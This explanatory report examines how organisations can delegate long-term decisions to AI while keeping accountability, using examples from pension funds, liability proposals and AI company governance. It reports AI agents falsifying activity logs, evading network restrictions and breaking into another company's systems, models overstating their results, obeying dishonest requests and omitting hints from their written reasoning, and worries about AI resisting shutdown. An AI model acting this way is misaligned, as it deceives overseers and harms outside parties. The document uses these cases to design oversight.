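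A second round in November used newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In research tasks, they tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. A decider that settles for its first attempt has not really examined the alternatives, and one that prefers its own work is unlikely to revise it.

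Models can also be too confident about what they have achieved. In another Epoch test, agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Their best efforts produced 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers its title question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

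These are mostly failures of judgement, and the evidence on human deciders gives little reason to think a personal stake would correct them. A stake might make a person go back and try again, but an organisation can pay for the extra computing and instruct a model to make ten attempts.

### Giving an AI system something to lose

Some lawyers and computer scientists would rather address the AI's lack of a stake directly. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that holding only humans liable will not be enough. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, the law could punish both the employee and any manager who should have prevented it. People who use AI agents are often like a manager who could not have known, because checking every decision would defeat the purpose of delegating.

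Punishing an agent requires finding it, which is difficult when one agent can create 17 copies of itself, hire others and then vanish. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with consistent goals. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", to provide both:

1. A human owns the A-corp, but AI agents run it. It can hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name.
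2. Agents can act for the A-corp only with its digital certificate, so anyone can trace an action to the company and its owner.
3. The A-corp owns the money and computing power that its agents need to pursue their goals.
4. If it causes harm, a court can take some of those resources.

The agents in charge would then have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents whose goals match theirs. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. The scheme requires only that an agent has goals and that losing resources makes them harder to achieve, so the agent would bear the consequences of its choices in this limited sense even if it could not suffer or feel fear.

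*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) bases a similar idea on maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. The paper describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent then caused harm, a court could seize its money or stop its software. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could be punished without having the right to vote.

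For decisions about the distant future, this has one attraction that no rule about ministers can offer. An A-corp could still exist when the consequences arrive, and a court in 2126 could make it pay for a choice it made in 2026. But it would need to have enough money left. Limited liability creates the same problem here as it did for banks. Suppose an A-corp has $1 million, and a shortcut would earn it $100,000 but has a 5% chance of causing $50 million of damage. The A-corp can lose only what it owns, so its average result from the shortcut is:

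0.95 × $100,000 − 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $45,000

The shortcut is profitable, although it causes $2.5 million of damage on average. Requiring a reserve or insurance could reduce the problem, as Finland's waste fund does, but somebody would still have to estimate the damage in advance.

DeBardeleben raises the more basic objection that a system that cares about its own survival or reputation may resist being shut down, or hide its faults to keep its authority. Insecure people also defend their failures, as in Fox and Staw's experiment. Arbel and colleagues cite the blackmail experiment as evidence that AI systems already pursue goals their makers did not intend, but the experiment also illustrates the danger of giving a system more to protect. They acknowledge that other writers see an AI system's pursuit of resources as a risk, but reply that the same resources give the law some leverage over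 the system.

That leverage lasts only as long as courts can take the resources away. The proposal therefore seems best suited to ordinary commercial harms, such as fraud or a broken contract, where victims can sue within a few years. It is much less convincing for an agent that controls a power grid, or for one whose mistakes will take a century to appear.

### No election to win

An AI system's lack of a personal future could also be an advantage. Like an independent central banker, it does not face re-election and gains nothing from a short boom. Unlike many central bankers, it also does not hope for another job afterwards.

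An AI system also has no reputation tied up in an old decision. Staw and colleagues found that Californian banks recognised more bad loans after their senior managers changed. An institution could get a new reviewer for far less than the cost of replacing a manager by starting a fresh copy of a model that has no memory of approving the previous stage.

Developers can also try to train a model to hold values that elections and careers tend to discourage, such as concern for people in 2100. GPT-5.2's conduct in the nuclear games gives this idea some support. It kept holding back in the open-ended games even though this made it lose. The games with deadlines showed that such restraint can give way, though even then the model tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Payne suspects that the restraint came from training in which people rated the model's answers, but nobody outside OpenAI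 can confirm it.

Training is an imprecise way to instil values. Arbel and colleagues compare it to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, since the puppy may conclude that the bedroom is "fair game". A developer can reward thousands of careful decisions and still not know what the model will do in a situation unlike any of them. When the model answers a question about the next century, nobody today can check the answer against the result, so such a mistake could go unnoticed for a very long time.

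The model's values also depend on people who do have careers. A company under pressure to release a product may train its model to give answers that please customers now, and a government could commission a model that shares its own view of the public debt. The model would have no personal ambition but would still apply its makers' short-sighted preferences, perhaps more consistently than any official could. Fresh copies would not correct this, because they would have the same training. Hong also reports that models favor their own work, which makes a copy of the model that wrote a plan a doubtful choice to review it.

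A model may also be replaced much sooner than a minister. Epoch was testing Claude Fable 5.1 in October and Fable 5.2 by November. Finland's nuclear waste repository will need decisions until the 2120s, so any model that advised on it today would be replaced many times. Someone would have to check that each new model still gave weight to the interests of the people the previous one had been trained to protect.

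## How can people delegate judgement to AI without losing seriousness?

However often AI models change, people will still write their instructions and decide what to do with the answers. Suppose an American public pension fund has $240 million and must pay out $1 billion in 20 years. Safe bonds yield 4% a year, and the fund hopes to earn 7% on its own investments. Its board asks an AI system which discount rate to use:

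| Discount rate | Debt today | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $258 million | $18 million |
| 6% | $312 million | $72 million |
| 5% | $377 million | $137 million |
| 4% | $456 million | $216 million |

The government that pays into the fund would like the answer to be 7%, and the board members will lose little if that is too optimistic. If the board asks an AI system the wrong question, the resulting decision can be careless even when the system does its work well.

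### Profit on a dial

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as all sixes. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

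| Who reported, and on what instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program, given an exact rule for each roll | About 75% |
| A program, trained on example data the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program, set on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results. The results for the dial slightly overstate how much people cheated, because it had seven settings and anything short of full accuracy counted as cheating. But between a third and a half of the participants who used it cheated as much as they could, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because nobody had to tell the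 program to lie.

In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask the model for more. But GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests, while human agents carried out 42%, even though they earned a bonus for obeying. In a similar game about paying tax, the figures were 61% and 26%.

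The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness did little to stop three of the four models from misreporting die rolls. The most effective warning was a flat ban on doing so, placed at the end of the user's request. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may obey dishonest requests less readily.

A pension board can lead an AI system to understate the pension debt without noticing, simply by asking for "a rate that keeps contributions affordable". It would be safer to ask the system to estimate what the investments will earn and to report the debt at every rate in the table. The board should also explicitly tell the system to ignore the government's budget, so that affordability doesn't influence the estimate.

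### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Good instructions do not help much if the board then accepts whatever the AI produces. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would be a mistake. Participants could always decline to answer.

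In one of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one:

| Condition | Answered "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often, and those who could ask for it got more answers right. But they were still far less willing to admit ignorance than people without AI. This effect was just as large when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested. In another experiment, access to AI roughly doubled people's confidence in their answers.

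The experiments suggest that a board should find out what its members think before it shows them the system's answer, though film trivia is very different from pension policy and the experiments don't show how often AI advice is right. Each member could privately write down a plausible range of rates and the evidence that would change it. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who had recorded a position tended to defend it, but members may have less to defend if they write down a range and keep it private during the discussion.

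The evidence that AI advice weakens people's sense of responsibility is mixed. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI, although an indirect measure of how much control they felt rose in the morally difficult cases. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who used an AI to help divide money gave the other person significantly less. Generous people were more likely to use it, perhaps because they would have felt worse about deciding alone to keep the money. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports that people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over, even though they generally accepted that they were responsible.

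Human advisers may have much the same effect. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites earlier work in which people felt they shared responsibility equally with a human or an AI adviser. In the paper's own experiment, observers could pay to punish people who had acted selfishly. They punished less if an adviser had recommended selfishness, whether that adviser was a person or an AI, so a trustee who blames the software can expect about as much leniency as one who blames a consultant.

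### The person who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the blame sometimes falls on someone who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the nearest human operator takes the blame.

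One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. No instrument in the control room showed the reactor's water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but other people had designed the control room and decided to keep the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

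In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Vasquez was partly to blame, since her job was to watch the road and investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* reports that investigators also cited Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

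At a pension fund, the crumple zone (the person blamed when the system fails) could be a junior actuary who forwards the system's recommendation and signs the cover note. The trustees chose the system and wrote its instructions, so they should sign instead. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that every important decision involving advanced AI have a named owner senior enough for the name to matter. They would also have the record show who objected beforehand and whether the owner overruled them. They warn against making the owner a scapegoat for the whole institution, so they want any later review to judge the decision rather than its outcome.

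### What the board should settle first

An AI system makes it very cheap to shop for advice. A board that dislikes one consultant's answer has to pay for another, but it can put the same question to a model 20 times in a few minutes. Suppose the model recommends 7% or more only once in every ten runs. The chance of getting at least one such answer in 20 tries is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The board should therefore decide beforehand how many times to ask the AI system the question, publish every answer and use the median. The record has to come from software that the board cannot edit. The AI system should not keep the record either. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 falsified their own activity logs.

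The board should also decide what happens if nobody approves the recommendation. If the old 7% rate stays in force until then, everyone who wants low contributions has a reason to delay, whereas requiring the fund to use 4% in the meantime gives them a reason to produce good evidence quickly. Approval then becomes a hold point where delay has consequences, as Posiva discovered when its repository stayed closed because its paperwork was unfinished.

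Hold points work well with AI because an organisation can withhold the passwords and permissions a system needs for the next step. They also matter more with AI than with people. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that an agent can make several decisions without stopping, so a person may see the result only when it is too late to intervene. The pension system should be able to draft a recommendation but not to change the fund's accounts or send the government a bill.

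Such barriers can fail. Between May and July 2026, the agents at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July. Someone should therefore test whether the system can get past a hold point.

Setting money aside to cover losses also works when an organisation delegates to AI, because it does not depend on the system caring about those losses. Courts already push organisations to bear the losses their AI causes. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, describe an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly offered a customer a discounted fare. In 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the offer.

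The pension board's mistake would cost much more and take much longer to appear. Suppose the board assumes a 6% return and reports a shortfall of $72 million, when a 4% assumption would give $216 million. The law could require the government to put a quarter of the difference, or $36 million, into a ring-fenced fund, and return the money only if the investments keep pace with the 6% assumption. Insurance is more useful for errors that an auditor can find within a year or two, such as a faulty formula. Few insurers would cover the risk of poor stock returns over 20 years, and a very high premium would suggest that they consider the risk large.

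### Reasons that cost nothing

Written reasons are the safeguard that weakens most when judgement is delegated to AI. A person who has to justify a decision must spend time on it and may discover a problem while writing. But a model can produce 40 fluent pages in favour of 7%, and another 40 in favour of 4%, at almost no cost.

The reasons an AI gives may also leave out what changed its answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may leave out less, but a board can't easily tell from the text whether anything is missing.

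The board can learn more by running the same request twice, once saying that the government faces a budget crisis and once saying that it has a large surplus. Neither fact affects what stocks will earn over 20 years. If the system recommends a higher rate in the crisis version, the budget is wrongly influencing its recommendation, whatever reasons its report gives.

The report should still disclose enough for somebody else to redo the work:

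- the exact instructions, the model's version and the result of every run
- the assumed return on each type of investment, with a range as well as an average
- the debt at 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%
- the evidence that would lower the recommended rate

These disclosures remain useful even if the model wrote them effortlessly, because an actuary can check a number without knowing how much work went into it. The second item also requires the board to state its uncertainty, which a single recommended rate would hide.

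### A reviewer who can refuse

Checking requires a reviewer who does not share the adviser's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a serious flaw 20% of the time. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, they will all miss the same flaw only 0.8% of the time:

0.2³ = 0.008

Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of its misses come from a blind spot they all share. All three will then miss the same flaw about 10% of the time, and a hundred copies would do hardly any better.

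Buying models from different companies is a limited safeguard, because the models can make the same mistakes. In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one popular set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model is cheap and worth consulting, but the power to reject a decision should belong to a person who can check it by other methods.

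For the pension board, that person could be an outside actuary with the legal power to reject any rate above the bond yield if the evidence for it is inadequate. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who pays a supervisor and who can fire them. If the board can do both, the actuary is in much the same position as the pollution auditors in Gujarat whom the factories chose and paid. The state could instead assign actuaries at random and pay them from a levy on all its pension funds.

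This works because the board sets a discount rate only about once a year. Many AI systems make thousands of decisions a day, and a person who has to approve them all may stop reading. Stanford Law School cites a system at the American health insurer Cigna that reportedly let doctors reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Even a conscientious reviewer who has 3,000 cases to get through in an eight-hour day has less than ten seconds for each. To spend five minutes on each case, the organisation would need more than 30 reviewers.

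Reading a few cases properly is often better than skimming many. If 2% of an AI system's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who examines 200 chosen at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one bad one, provided they can recognise it. This is a good way to discover that the system has a problem, but it doesn't help the people whose cases nobody read. They need a quick way to appeal to somebody with the power to change the decision.

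Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that some people deserve a human decision even if an AI would have decided correctly. Someone who loses cover for life-saving treatment, for example, should hear it from a person who understands what that means for them. The argument applies equally to overloaded people, since a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on the claim does not meet this standard.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act also warns that people tend to rely too heavily on automated advice. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

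These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to those dates in May 2026. A European pension board's choice of discount rate would probably fall outside the rules, because the list mainly covers decisions about individuals. The rules also do not specify how many cases one person may oversee, and Cigna's review was so thin because each reviewer had too many.

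### Scoring the advice before the pensions fall due

Nobody will know for 20 years whether the recommended rate was too high, but the board can start scoring the system within months. Every January the board could ask the system for the probabilities that inflation will exceed 3%, that bond yields will end the year above 4%, and that more than 500 members will retire, and later grade its answers with the Brier score. A model can answer thousands of such questions in an afternoon, far more than any human forecaster, so in this respect scoring suits AI systems better than it suits people.

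The board has to test the model on questions about the future, because its training data may include what happened in past years. A thousand questions about one year also provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones, since a single market crash could determine the answers to hundreds of them. A new version of the model needs its own track record, which the board can build by asking the old and new versions the same questions for a year before it switches.

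Scores cannot settle the choice of rate itself. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the average over n years has a standard error of:

12 / √n

After ten years, the standard error is still about 3.8 points. It would have to fall to about 1 point to distinguish a true average of 7% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence, and that would take 144 years. Short-run questions can show whether the system is overconfident. For example, its 80% ranges should contain the result about 80% of the time. If they contain it only half the time, the board has good reason to distrust the system's 20-year range too. The board could agree in advance to go back to a rate close to the bond yield in that case.

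### Who can stop an AI company?

The companies that build AI systems also make decisions whose consequences may fall on other people much later. Two of the largest, Anthropic and OpenAI, have given some power over their businesses to bodies with a public mission.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangements to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

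The trustees resemble independent central bankers, and one of them, Ben Bernanke, is a former chair of the Federal Reserve. But Federal Reserve governors serve for 14 years. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted before the share sale that Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A difficult trustee could therefore lose the seat quickly if the others wanted to avoid conflict.

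The board also has a check on the trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that, for one of the four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice and send it to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. So an executive the trust is supposed to check can help contest one of its appointments, and many of the employees who would then vote own shares in the company.

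It is less clear who could stop a dangerous product. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque but reports that it can block company decisions. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on whether to release a risky model. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the share sale to put increasing pressure on the whole structure.

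On paper, OpenAI's non-profit foundation has broader powers than Anthropic's trustees. It can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and its safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But the foundation owns 26% of the company, so it has much more to gain from growth than the trustees do, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which should make it easier for him to halt a release.

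A legal power may have little practical force, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review found that the dispute was about trust rather than AI safety. Even so, any director who now considers stopping a valuable product knows that defying the staff and investors could have the same result.

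Outside critics doubt that Anthropic would pause when it mattered. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The organisers pointed out that in February the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That change looks like Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency. Anthropic could reply that pausing alone would let less careful rivals move ahead, but that was equally true when it made the commitments.

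On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. That is a real sacrifice, made early, for a company competing this closely. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic also set the delay itself and can end it at will, whereas Posiva had to wait for STUK.

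Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but note that a bank supervisor can also issue orders and does not depend on the bank for pay. They want each company to publish who can stop a system and whether anyone has used or tested that power. They would prefer an honest "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process. A company could publish this information without waiting for its rivals or a new law.
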